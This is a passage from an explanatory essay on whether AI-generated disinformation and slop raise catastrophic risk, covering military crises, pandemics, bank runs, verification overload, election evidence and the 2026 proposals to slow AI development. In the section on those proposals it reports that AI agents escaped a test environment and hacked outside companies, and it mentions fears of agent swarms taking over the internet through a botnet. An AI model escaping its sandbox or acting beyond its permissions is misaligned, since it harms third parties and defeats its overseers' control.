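Wan thinks AI-enabled disinformation could easily have led to a longer conflict and possibly a direct nuclear confrontation. His evidence is mostly about the amount of false material and the effort needed to counter it. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, said dealing with fake news had taken up 15% of the armed forces' time, according to a *Times of India* headline that Wan cites. If that is even roughly right, it's a striking amount of time and good support for Lin's point about overload. But the figure looks like a rough estimate, and it doesn't separate AI fakes from recycled footage or ordinary rumours.

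Wan does not identify any commander who acted on a fake. Chauhan called it far-fetched to suggest that either side had come close to using nuclear weapons. He had reason to present his forces as in control, but he also knew far more than the public about what they had been doing. Senior officers from the two armies spoke by telephone on 10 May and agreed to stop firing.

### The Iran war of 2026

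The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and false images of the war spread online almost at once. They showed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln sinking, explosions at US military facilities and fires in Tel Aviv. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare* describes the material as a mix of deepfakes and recycled video.

Some of it was definitely AI-made. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the news agency AFP found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to pictures made with its AI tools, in a fake satellite image. The image also contained nonsensical map coordinates, but it still spread on Instagram, Threads and X. At about the same time, accounts appeared that posed as open-source investigators, who use public evidence such as satellite pictures to work out what has happened in a war.

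These fakes could mislead some audiences much more easily than others. The US Navy knows whether its own carrier is afloat, but journalists and the public do not. They have relied on open-source investigators because governments at war censor information. A government with few satellites of its own might also use public images to judge whether its missiles had hit anything. If it wrongly believed it had destroyed a base, it might overestimate its strength and refuse to negotiate.

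There is no good evidence that this happened. AI Frontiers notes that all sides used AI to find targets, and that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, but it does not link AI to the decision to go to war. The war is also a limited test of the nuclear argument, because Iran had no nuclear weapon to use in response to a false alarm.

### Why leaders might not be fooled

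None of the three crises led to nuclear use, but three cases are too few to show that the danger was small. Even if each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear use, there would have been about a 73% chance that all three ended without it. Researchers have to study near misses, as airlines do, because waiting for enough disasters to learn from would be unacceptable.

A stronger objection is that governments have satellites, radar, intercepted messages and spies, so they do not depend on social media for news of a nuclear attack. The Washington Times (2022) reported that, when Russia made its dirty-bomb claim, a senior American military official told reporters that the United States monitored the matter closely every day and that the Ukrainians were not building such a bomb. In a case like that, even a large number of convincing fake videos would probably not have changed the Pentagon's assessment.

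Secret sources, though, are better at locating a bomber than at revealing what a leader plans to do with it, and some nuclear-armed states have much better sources than others. Leaders also get information from outside their intelligence briefings. According to AI Frontiers, deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and promoted them online. Days after the 2025 ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister told the country's senate that a British newspaper had praised the Pakistani air force, quoting a front page that turned out to be fake. The mistake was embarrassing, but much less serious than ordering a strike because of a fake.

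AI Frontiers also argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always be a matter of politics and war. It makes this point to answer the fear that governments will let AI launch the weapons, but the point also applies to false content. A president deciding whether to risk millions of lives will weigh the military balance and the likely retaliation, and a viral clip should have little influence.

Defenders of the risk-factor argument can answer that public opinion is part of politics, and a frightened or furious public can make it harder for a leader to back down. Meduza's *Hacked emergency alert apps spread fake nuclear warnings in Russia and Ukraine* (2026) reports that hackers broke into official alert apps in both countries on 2 November 2026. Russians received warnings that nuclear warheads were on their way to every region of the country, and Ukrainians received a mocking message about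 a Russian missile. The hackers needed no AI, because people had reason to trust the apps. Ordinary people, unlike military commanders, had no sensors of their own to check.

In May 2025 many Indians and Pakistanis heard that their own side was winning. This false good news may have led some to demand further attacks, but it may also have made the ceasefire easier to accept, because a government can stop fighting without looking weak if its citizens think it has won. Wan does not compare the two effects, which would be difficult.

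The danger AI adds is probably clearest when nobody knows who made a fake. In 2022 everyone knew that the dirty-bomb claim came from the Russian government. Western officials could call Moscow, and they could encourage India and China to oppose nuclear use publicly, which American officials later said had helped deter Putin. They also avoided nuclear alerts and bomber patrols, which Russia might have read as preparation for an attack. With an anonymous fake, officials have nobody to call, and each side may suspect the other. If Lin is right that AI lets many more groups make convincing fakes, crises involving anonymous fakes should become more common.

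Changes in nuclear policy could make such confusion more dangerous. Wan notes that Russia widened the conditions for using its nuclear weapons in 2024, and that North Korea adopted a policy of pre-emptive attack in 2022. If more kinds of event might justify a nuclear response, a wider range of false reports could influence the decision to launch one.

### Pandemics and financial panics

Disinformation may make other emergencies more dangerous too. *AI Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), a memo in the *Journal of Science Policy & Governance*, argues that flooding people with convincing falsehoods is especially destructive during an emergency. The harm depends on who has to make the decisions and how long a false belief lasts.

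Pandemics look more exposed than nuclear crises in both respects. They last for months or years, and the outcome depends on millions of people who decide for themselves, without an intelligence service to consult, whether to stay at home, see a doctor or get vaccinated. False beliefs have killed people in this way without AI. In early 2020 hundreds of Iranians died after drinking methanol, many of them because of rumours that alcohol protected against covid-19.

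A modest effect could also count as a catastrophe. The World Health Organization estimated that the covid-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If false content made a similar pandemic 7% deadlier, it would add about a million deaths, the threshold in the expert survey. The 7% is hypothetical, and AI-generated content might have a much smaller effect. It would also have to compete with falsehoods from people in power, whom the public may find more persuasive. The psychologist Lisa Fazio, whom Drollette quotes, accuses the current leaders of the US health department of spreading health misinformation.

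Financial markets react much faster, but they can recover faster too. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Within about three minutes, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1%. Companies in the broader S&P 500 index lost about $136 billion in market value. The Associated Press and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

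On paper, the fall exceeded the survey's threshold of $100 billion in losses. Almost all the value came back, so it was not a catastrophe, although some people who sold at the bottom lost money. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon had a smaller effect. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% before local officials denied that anything had happened. In both cases, reporters and officials could quickly check a single fact, and buyers returned after the check.

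A bank run is harder to reverse, because the bank may fail before anyone corrects the story. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw 42 billion dollars on a single day in March 2023, and regulators closed it the next morning. The bank had suffered large losses, so customers had reason to worry, but a false rumour could do similar damage to a bank that was already weak, or to a sound one that couldn't raise cash quickly enough. Central banks can lend to a sound bank until the rumour passes. False content would probably have to set off runs on many banks at once, or reach a financial system already close to failing, to cause catastrophic losses.

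## The case that faster and more capable models amplify existing harms

Fraud, spam and propaganda are much older than generative AI. People who worry about faster models argue that AI makes these harms larger, perhaps too large for the institutions that have so far contained them. Their argument covers quicker and cheaper output, more frequent releases, and growing capability. These changes often happen together, but they do harm in different ways, so a policy that slows the release of new models may not affect the price of generating text.

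### Cheap text, convincing fakes and frequent releases

AI-generated text became almost free within two years. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index tracked the lowest price of a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so at the later price ten thousand 1,000-word articles cost about a dollar in total. The strongest models cost far more, but spammers seldom need them.

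For bulk publishing, speed matters less than price. At 100 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial service, a model writes a 1,000-word article in about 13 seconds, and a publisher can run many copies at once. In June 2026 Google advertised a model called DiffusionGemma as four times faster at generating text, though the headline did not specify what it was faster than. A speedup like that helps a content farm mainly if it also lowers the cost per article. It could matter more in live phone fraud, where a fake voice has to answer without a suspicious pause.

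Low prices also make new kinds of fraud profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scam earns $1,000 from one recipient in 100,000, an average of one cent per message. The fraudster loses money if a personal message costs ten cents to write, but keeps nearly all of that cent if it costs a hundredth of a cent. At the lower cost, the fraudster profits more by writing to more people.

In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a California cybersecurity firm that cut the time it took to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. At that rate, an employee who could write 32 emails in an eight-hour day could write 640. Narayanan also cites research from Columbia University's engineering school, which found that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025. Spammers clearly adopted the tools quickly, but the figure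 doesn't show that people received more spam or that more of it worked, because some spammers may only have changed how they write.

More capable models can make each message more effective, so the harm can grow even if the number of messages does not. Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing passwords or other secrets, and one security company claims that people click on AI-generated ones more than four times as often as on human-written ones. Narayanan warns that this figure deserves little weight because it comes from a vendor and nobody has independently replicated it.

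More capable models can also take over campaign work beyond writing messages. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, describe AI agents that could study an audience, produce text and images for it, and revise them according to how people respond. They say that computing power, rather than human labour, now limits disinformation campaigns, but this probably goes further than their evidence. One of their main examples, a group of agents that researchers built to investigate foreign propaganda, suggests what propagandists could do with similar agents, but not how many are doing it.

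Frequent releases mainly cause trouble for defenders. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that, at the current pace, new models that significantly raise the stakes of misuse would arrive every couple of weeks. If a company updated its fraud filter twice a year, about 13 such models would come out between updates. Not all of them would defeat the filter, but its makers would have to keep testing it.

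New models take time to change society, though. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan stresses that "adoption happens at human speed". Figures in the slides, now somewhat old, show that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Slow adoption should delay harms as well as benefits, but perhaps not equally. A fraudster can switch models in an afternoon, while a court or a tax office has to buy the software, test it and perhaps change its rules.

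### Effort as a filter

Narayanan's main argument concerns the people who receive all this text. Organisations used to rely on writing taking effort. Few people would spend an evening on a grant proposal or a comment on a proposed regulation without a serious reason, so the effort limited the number of submissions and gave recipients some evidence that the sender was serious. Narayanan lists 50 kinds of communication in which AI has removed much of that effort, including insurance claims, letters to elected officials and tips to journalists.

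Even accurate, well-written material can cause trouble. A hundred accurate, polite letters can take as long to read as a hundred bad ones. Once one person can produce them in a few minutes, readers can no longer take them as evidence that a hundred people care.

Narayanan considers a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye at Yale the best evidence for this mechanism. They examined 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on the website Freelancer.com. Using AI raised applicants' callback rate by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%. But the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 51%. Because well-tailored letters had become easy to produce, employers could learn less from them and turned to other signals, such as applicants' work history.

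This supports Narayanan's argument, but it also shows that people can adapt when a signal stops working. Employers found another signal within a few years, though the change probably hurt capable newcomers who had no work history.

A more optimistic essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that credibility has become easy to fake before, and that people tend to respond by inventing new institutions to help them decide what deserves attention. For example, email removed the cost of a stamp, spam followed, and email providers built filters that now stop most of it. If the essay is right, the danger is mostly in the years between the loss of the old filter and the arrival of a good replacement.

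### An office that can check 1,200 items

In *Epistemic Destabilization* (2025), Bhavneet Singh, an independent researcher in New Delhi, offers a general theory of how the verification gap affects the work of reviewers, editors, judges and teachers. The theory describes three processes that reinforce one another. Claims multiply faster than anyone can check them. AI tools and their users recycle earlier AI output, which drifts away from the facts. Overworked checkers start to judge by style or the number of citations, which are quick to assess. Financial incentives reinforce these processes, since companies profit from volume while few people pay for checking.

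Singh expresses the strain on checkers as a ratio:

fatigue = load / (attention × resolution)

Load is the amount of AI-made or recycled material, attention is the time and effort checkers can give each item, and resolution is how finely they can tell good work from bad. If the load doubles and the time per item halves, fatigue quadruples.

The paper analyses no new data, and one of its examples supports both sides. In the American case Mata v. Avianca (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Singh uses the case to show that fabricated citations can survive a first check if the style is right. But the opposing lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the lawyers who had cited them.

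An example with invented numbers shows what happens when production outpaces checking. An office can check 1,200 items a month. It receives 1,000, of which 100 are bad, and checks them all. Then AI generation adds 2,000 bad items a month, so the office receives 3,000, of which 2,100 are bad. Staff can now check only 40% of what arrives. If they pick items at random, about 1,260 bad items and 540 good ones go unchecked each month.

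The damage depends on what the office does with items it has not checked. If it lets them through, 1,260 bad items a month reach the public, where none did before. If it holds them back, it clears only 360 good items a month instead of 900, which hurts honest senders. If the flood continues and the office keeps everything, the queue grows by 1,800 items a month and reaches 18 months of work after a year.

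As long as the office receives more than it can check, the result depends on one ratio:

share checked = items the office can check / items it receives

| Situation | Items received | Bad items among them | Items the office can check | Share checked | Bad items unexamined | Good items waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap generation | 1,000 | 100 | 1,200 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 bad items added | 3,000 | 2,100 | 1,200 | 40% | 1,260 | 540 |
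| Same flood, checking 2.5 times as fast | 3,000 | 2,100 | 3,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| No flood, but each check takes twice as long | 1,000 | 100 | 600 | 60% | 40 | 360 |

Faster checking can therefore offset faster production. The number of items has tripled, but the office had some spare capacity, so it can clear them all by checking 2.5 times as fast. More capable models can also overload the office even if the number of items stays at the original 1,000. If they make bad items so convincing that each check takes twice as long, the office falls behind.

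Staff could also use an automatic filter instead of picking items at random. Suppose it rejects 90% of the bad items and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Of the 3,000 items, it would pass 210 bad and 855 good ones, and the office could check them all, though 45 good items would be lost. But if generation became cheaper still and added 20,000 bad items instead of 2,000, the same filter would pass 2,865 items, and the office would again be unable to check them all, reaching only about 42%.

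Singh's warning sign, the "resilience gradient", is the growth of checking capacity minus the growth of production. Singh expects the system to move towards collapse if the gradient stays negative, and would reject the model if checking keeps pace. This measure leaves out how much capacity an office starts with. Suppose the original office adds 5 checks a month while submissions rise by 10. The gradient is negative, yet the office can check everything for the next 40 months. After the flood, an office that adds 20 checks a month while submissions stay level has a positive gradient, but it needs 90 months before it can check each month's submissions.

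### Why amplified harms may stay small

Slop may make up a smaller share of what better models write. Loth and colleagues cite Sandrini and Somogyi (2023), who found that early generative AI leads news readers towards deceptive content, but that benefits emerge once the technology has developed far enough. The total amount of false content could still rise. If a content farm's share of false articles falls from 10% to 2% while its output grows from 100 articles to 1,000, it publishes 20 false articles instead of 10. A randomly chosen article is then one-fifth as likely to be false, but fact-checkers have twice as many false articles to find, among ten times as many articles.

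More capable models do not stop determined liars from lying, but Loth and colleagues point out that the same models that generate misinformation can also help detect it.

Publishing more AI text doesn't mean people read more of it, either, since it is more common on sites that few others link to. Weedon and colleagues argue that volume overwhelms institutions' filters as well as people's attention, but readers can ignore articles, while courts and insurers often have a duty to deal with whatever arrives. The example of the office therefore describes courts and insurers much better than the web as a whole.

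A harm can also grow several times over and stay well short of catastrophe. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024. Reported losses would have to grow sixfold to reach the expert survey's threshold of $100 billion in a single year. Many victims never report a fraud, so the true total is higher. But these losses are spread across many people and many months, which an economy can usually absorb more easily than a sudden loss of the same size.

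The link to catastrophe is stronger if the overloaded office is supposed to detect rare disasters. Suppose one of the 900 good items in the example is the first report of a dangerous outbreak. If staff pick at random, there is a 60% chance that nobody reads it that month. In practice, health agencies can first read reports from hospitals and laboratories they know. Agencies that depend on tips from strangers are more vulnerable because they can't ignore unfamiliar senders.

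### The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

Leaders of several AI companies called for slower development in 2026, but their main reasons had little to do with information. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI could soon automate AI research and might then improve faster than people can understand or control. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter does not mention misinformation, fraud or slop.

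The letter mentions "emerging risks", a phrase broad enough to include these harms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks the phrase is ambiguous on purpose, so that people with different worries could sign. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who hoped that slower progress would help avoid a "grayslop future", which seems to have meant one in which AI minds all become alike, not one full of false news.

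The events before the letter mostly involved hacking and automation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. In June it disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

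In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives AI's growing role in building its successors and the July hack as his two reasons for slowing down. The risks he names are loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would pass the expert survey's threshold, but slop would play no part in causing it.

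Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. None is specifically about AI-generated content. The risk assessments could cover propaganda or fraud if lawmakers asked for that, but Amodei opens with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Mowshowitz's response, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), treats deepfakes and content labels as ordinary regulatory questions, separate from rules for the most advanced models.

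OpenAI's leaders emphasize a different concern, but it is no closer to information harms. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who want to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

Amodei's argument that political institutions move slowly could nevertheless apply to information. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Institutions that check claims may be just as slow to adapt. A pause could give them time to prepare for more convincing fakes, though it could also delay better tools for checking.

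A pause in frontier research would do much less about cheap text. As part of the November plan, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. This does not change the price of an article, and spammers can keep using the models they already have. Singh's suggestions, such as minimum delays before claims are passed on and checkers who work independently, apply to the institutions that receive the material. The office with 1,200 checks a month would gain more from a decent filter than from a pause.

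## The case that the harms are overstated or of a different kind

False content can do harm only if people see it and it changes what they believe or do. Researchers who study propaganda and advertising have long found that it is hard to reach people and harder to change their minds, and several of them think that people who fear AI-generated content overlook this. Other critics accept that slop does damage but think it consists of small harms spread over a great many people.

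### Supply and demand

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, published in the year after ChatGPT's release, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) challenge the fears that AI will produce more misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader.

Some researchers argue that extra misinformation spreads further only if people could not already get as much as they wanted. But false stories were already plentiful and free, while good journalism is often behind a paywall, and the average internet user still reads very little misinformation. A small, very active group reads most of it. These people tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they go looking for it. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand matters more than supply. People also have limited time to read, so new false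 articles have to compete for the same few hours.

More convincing fakes may not help liars much either. Photoshop has made realistic forgeries possible for decades, but propagandists often put a false caption on a real photograph because that works well enough. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would rarely see the better fakes. AI can also help reliable journalists improve their work. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news for misinformation to gain more overall.

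That range follows from how rare misinformation is. Suppose that of every 100 news items a person reads, 99 are reliable and one is misleading. Reading 1% more reliable items then adds about one item, the same as doubling the number of misleading ones. This comparison makes sense for a population's average news reading, but it gives every item the same weight. In a crisis, one false report that reaches a minister could matter more than a million false stories about celebrities.

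AI makes tailored messages cheap to write, but the sender still has to pay for advertising or find another way to reach readers. Studies of political advertisements matched to people's personalities have found small effects at best. In 2023, the models also had no direct information about their users, which limited how well they could tailor messages.

Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive news media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere. This is a serious limitation for an argument about catastrophe. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, mainstream outlets in both countries broadcast false reports, so relying on mainstream news did not protect viewers.

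### The 2024 elections

Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) could test the sceptical argument against the national elections of 2023 and 2024. Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in them, and many commentators had predicted that AI would disrupt them.

Skeptics first argue that voters are hard to persuade by any means. Candidates, parties and other groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections. But Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments with nine of their own and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements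 from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no measurable difference in their political knowledge, views of the candidates or turnout.

If professional campaigns with huge budgets achieve so little, a content farm is unlikely to do much better. People also judge a message by its source, and AI can improve a video without improving the reputation of the person who posts it. Simon and Altay point out that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have far more influence than a polished one from an ordinary social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked the footage.

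They then collect counts of AI-generated misinformation. Garimella and Chauchard looked for it in Indian WhatsApp messages, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute tracked viral cases in Europe. The other counts come from fact-checkers, from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and from the News Literacy Project, which followed false claims about the American election.

| Election or platform | What the count covers | AI-generated |
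|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral messages, from a collection of 2 million | Fewer than 24, or about 1% |
| United Kingdom | Confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 |
| European Union and France | The same | 11 |
| Bangladesh | Items that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified | Less than 1% |
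| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

Much of the AI content that did appear in elections was not meant to deceive. In India, campaigns used AI to translate speeches and to imitate dead politicians. In Argentina, both main presidential candidates made flattering images of themselves and unflattering ones of each other. Arvind Narayanan, who warns that AI removes the effort organisations relied on as a filter, is much less worried about elections. He and Sayash Kapoor examined cases from around the world and found that half were not deceptive, and that the deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI.

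The counts may understate AI's share of written misinformation, perhaps by a good deal. Investigators can often recognise a fake voice or picture, but a false rumour written with ChatGPT looks like any other, so they would probably count it as human. Even a large undercount would not make the prediction of an election disaster correct, because a flood of persuasive falsehoods should have shown up in the polls or the results, whatever tool people had used to write them.

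A count also can't show how much damage a single item did. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording that seemed to implicate the leading pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and his pro-Russian rival won. Simon and Altay think deep divisions in Slovak society and distrust of its institutions explain the result better than the recording does. They are probably right, but we can't know how the election would have gone without the recording. Overall, they conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

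The sceptics deserve credit for forecasting correctly. Two of the 2023 paper's three authors wrote the 2025 paper, and they had expected small effects before the votes took place. By contrast, every participant in one expert working group admitted at the end of 2024 that they had expected AI to play a bigger role.

But an election is an unusual test, because most voters have long-standing party loyalties, while few people have a settled opinion on whether a missile has just hit an airbase. Simon and Altay note that mass persuasion can work very well on plain matters of fact. When Queen Elizabeth II died, and when Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, people changed their beliefs almost at once because the sources they trusted agreed. In a crisis, the same trust could lead people to believe a false report if a trusted outlet repeated it. The sceptical argument therefore depends heavily on trusted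 outlets getting the facts right very quickly.

### Premises under strain

Some of the sceptics' premises look weaker than they did. The claim that models know nothing about their users was out of date by 2025, as Simon and Altay acknowledge. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had begun to remember users' preferences, and experiments had shown that models could guess people's location and occupation from their Reddit posts. Simon and Altay reply that such data are often patchy or old, that AI companies are unlikely to share them with campaigns, and that there is little evidence that tailored messages persuade better than general ones. Persuasion experiments with newer models are relevant to that last point.

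The cost of reaching an audience, which the 2023 paper calls a bottleneck, can fall close to zero when a recommendation system promotes a video. In December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso used his phone and OpenAI's video model Sora 2 to make a fake news report of a coup in Paris. It drew more than 12 million views on Facebook and earned him about €7. Meta refused the French president's request to remove it. The teenager had no interest in French politics, according to Weedon and colleagues. He had previously posted clips of whales falling from the sky and lions attacking Parisians, and was trying whatever might attract viewers.

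French viewers could learn from any news channel that there had been no coup, and the video's 12 million views don't show that 12 million people believed it. But the case shows that someone with no reputation and no advertising budget can reach a very large audience. Weedon and colleagues also report that Google Discover, a personalised feed on mobile phones, promoted AI-written stories to millions of French users who had not gone looking for them, including one falsely claiming that banknotes would cease to exist.

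Social media companies now generate content as well as distribute it. Meta has a feed of AI-generated video called Vibes, and X has built in the chatbot Grok. A company that can write a message for a particular person and put it in their feed has removed much of the delivery problem that Simon and Altay describe. But demand still sets a limit. OpenAI's Sora app for AI-generated video peaked at about a million users, then fell below 500,000. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

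Another premise is that trusted sources avoid deception because exposure would ruin them, but a government with loyal supporters may lose little when critics expose its deception. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, at a protest against immigration enforcement. Someone had digitally altered it to make her appear to be crying and to darken her skin, and the post did not say so. Officials dismissed the altered image as a meme.

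Simon and Altay could fairly reply that this case supports them. They argue that politicians' willingness to lie matters more than the tools they use, and any competent photo editor could have altered the picture. But the 2024 results reflect that year's models and platforms, and the American midterm elections of November 2026 are a more recent test.

### Small costs to many people

Weedon and colleagues accept that there was little large-scale AI misinformation in the 2024 elections but, unlike the sceptics, they do not conclude that slop is harmless. Participants at the Columbia meeting in March 2026 drew up a scale, the "Slop Funnel", which sorts AI-generated content by how much harm it does and whether anyone intended the harm.

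Creative or useful material, such as art and help with writing, is at one end of the range of AI content. Low-quality slop comes next. It is often not harmful in any obvious way, but it takes up attention and makes good information harder to find. Deliberately harmful content, such as election misinformation, follows, and some participants doubted that "slop" was still the right word for it. Fraud, harassment and sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented are at the other end. Platforms broadly accept that they must act against these, even if they do it badly. Slop is harder for them to deal with because no single item clearly deserves removal.

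The harms from slop are spread across many people. Readers spend longer checking what they see, moderators and journalists have more to sort through, and search results become less useful. Weedon and colleagues warn that platforms may concentrate on plainly illegal content and ignore these harms because they are hard to measure.

An example with invented numbers shows how a minor nuisance could have a large financial cost. If two billion people each lost one minute a day to slop, they would lose about 12 billion hours a year. At $10 an hour, that time would be worth roughly $120 billion, which is more than the $100 billion threshold in the expert survey. Yet each person would lose only about six hours a year, which hardly anyone would call a catastrophe, so a financial threshold is a poor way to judge this kind of harm.

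Some people lose much more than six hours. The French Whisperer, who has made history videos for years, told the news site 404 Media that his views had fallen by about 60% in a year, and blamed competing AI-generated videos. One AI-narrated video on how medieval peasants survived cold nights had 2.3 million views. The French Whisperer may be wrong about the cause, since creators lose viewers for many reasons. Outside researchers can't easily check such claims, partly because Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public Facebook posts, in August 2024. Weedon and colleagues themselves say the evidence that slop is degrading the whole information system is uneven.

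Slop could also make deliberate deception easier. Renée DiResta, one of the participants, argued that targeted fakes are harder to notice in a feed full of obvious ones. She thinks the White House could pass off the altered photograph as a joke partly because it had posted cartoonish AI images for the previous year. If she is right, harmless-looking slop and serious manipulation are less separate than the funnel suggests. But governments also excused false images as jokes before AI, and we can't tell from one incident how much the earlier slop contributed.

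### Satire and dissent

Some content that looks like slop protects people or helps them criticise those in power. In Belarus, where open criticism of the government can lead to prison, the opposition created an AI candidate before a tightly controlled election. It was a chatbot called Yas Gaspadar that could talk to voters, and an opposition figure joked that nobody could arrest it. After Turkish authorities jailed the opposition leader Ekrem İmamoğlu in March 2025, his party played a speech in an AI copy of his voice to thousands of demonstrators. Younger protesters shared AI-generated pictures of riot police arresting the cartoon character Pikachu.

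AI helps these dissidents because it lets them produce content cheaply and anonymously, which is also why it helps content farms and propagandists. A rule against all crude or unlabelled AI images would remove the Pikachu pictures too, and a government could use the danger of slop as an excuse to enforce the rule against its critics. Weedon and colleagues recommend taking care not to suppress such speech.

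In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) defend slop, arguing that people collectively want more content than humans can supply and that slop helps meet this demand. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* places AI slop in a centuries-old pattern in which a new tool floods the public with rubbish, audiences adapt, and some of the excess becomes art.

Both arguments have limits when applied to catastrophe. People may want content that harms others, just as people who enjoy a cheap product may not notice the pollution from the factory. And even if people eventually adapt, as history and the example of spam filters suggest, they are vulnerable until they do.

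### Losing the means to judge

So and Long (2026), in *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop*, think the debate has focused too much on the content, and that the main failure is in people's capacity to evaluate it. Readers used to take fluent prose, a professional layout or a confident tone as evidence that someone competent had made the work. AI can now supply all of these at almost no cost, so they are much weaker evidence of competence.

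On this account, filtering out AI-generated content would not solve the problem. The same AI-written paragraph may be useful in a translated safety notice and misleading in a fake product review, and software that detects only whether a machine wrote it cannot distinguish these cases, however accurate it is. Research cited by So and Long found that detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of writing by non-native English speakers. Epoch AI's tests of newer detectors found far fewer false alarms on human writing in general, so that figure is probably a poor guide to the best current tools.

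So and Long offer a framework and no new data, but the studies they draw on suggest that people judge badly when they rely on appearance. In one, participants rated AI-generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones. In another, readers' accusations that a text was AI-written did not match the features that distinguish AI prose. So and Long propose studying how people judge content in practice, including through LinkedIn's button for marking posts as AI slop, and they say in advance what results would count against their predictions.

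So and Long's argument conflicts with the sceptics' on one important point. Simon and Altay think people can cope with realistic fakes because they rely on who is speaking, and AI cannot manufacture a trusted source. That is a good answer for someone who reads the same newspaper every day, but it is much less help to a scientific journal editor with a paper from an unknown author, or to a journalist looking at war footage from a new account. These people have to judge strangers, often on behalf of readers who trust them. If So and Long are right, information degradation would affect them first, and the public might notice only later, when trusted outlets made more mistakes.

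### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts

Westbrook (2026) writes in *AI Slop’s carnival of (im)possibilities* that people mostly describe slop as an existential threat, accusing it of killing the internet and speeding up social collapse. She sees this as expressing a civilisation's fear of its own destruction.

Such language can blur very different dangers. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines two publications that predict a decisive catastrophe from superintelligent AI, in which slop plays no part. Someone can accept or reject that prediction regardless of how serious they think slop is. The remedies also differ, since controls on dangerous biological research would do nothing about content farms, and a better spam filter would not stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control.

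The risk-factor version of the claim avoids most of this confusion because it does not put slop in the same category as a weapon. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how existing AI systems could worsen dangers that researchers had already identified.

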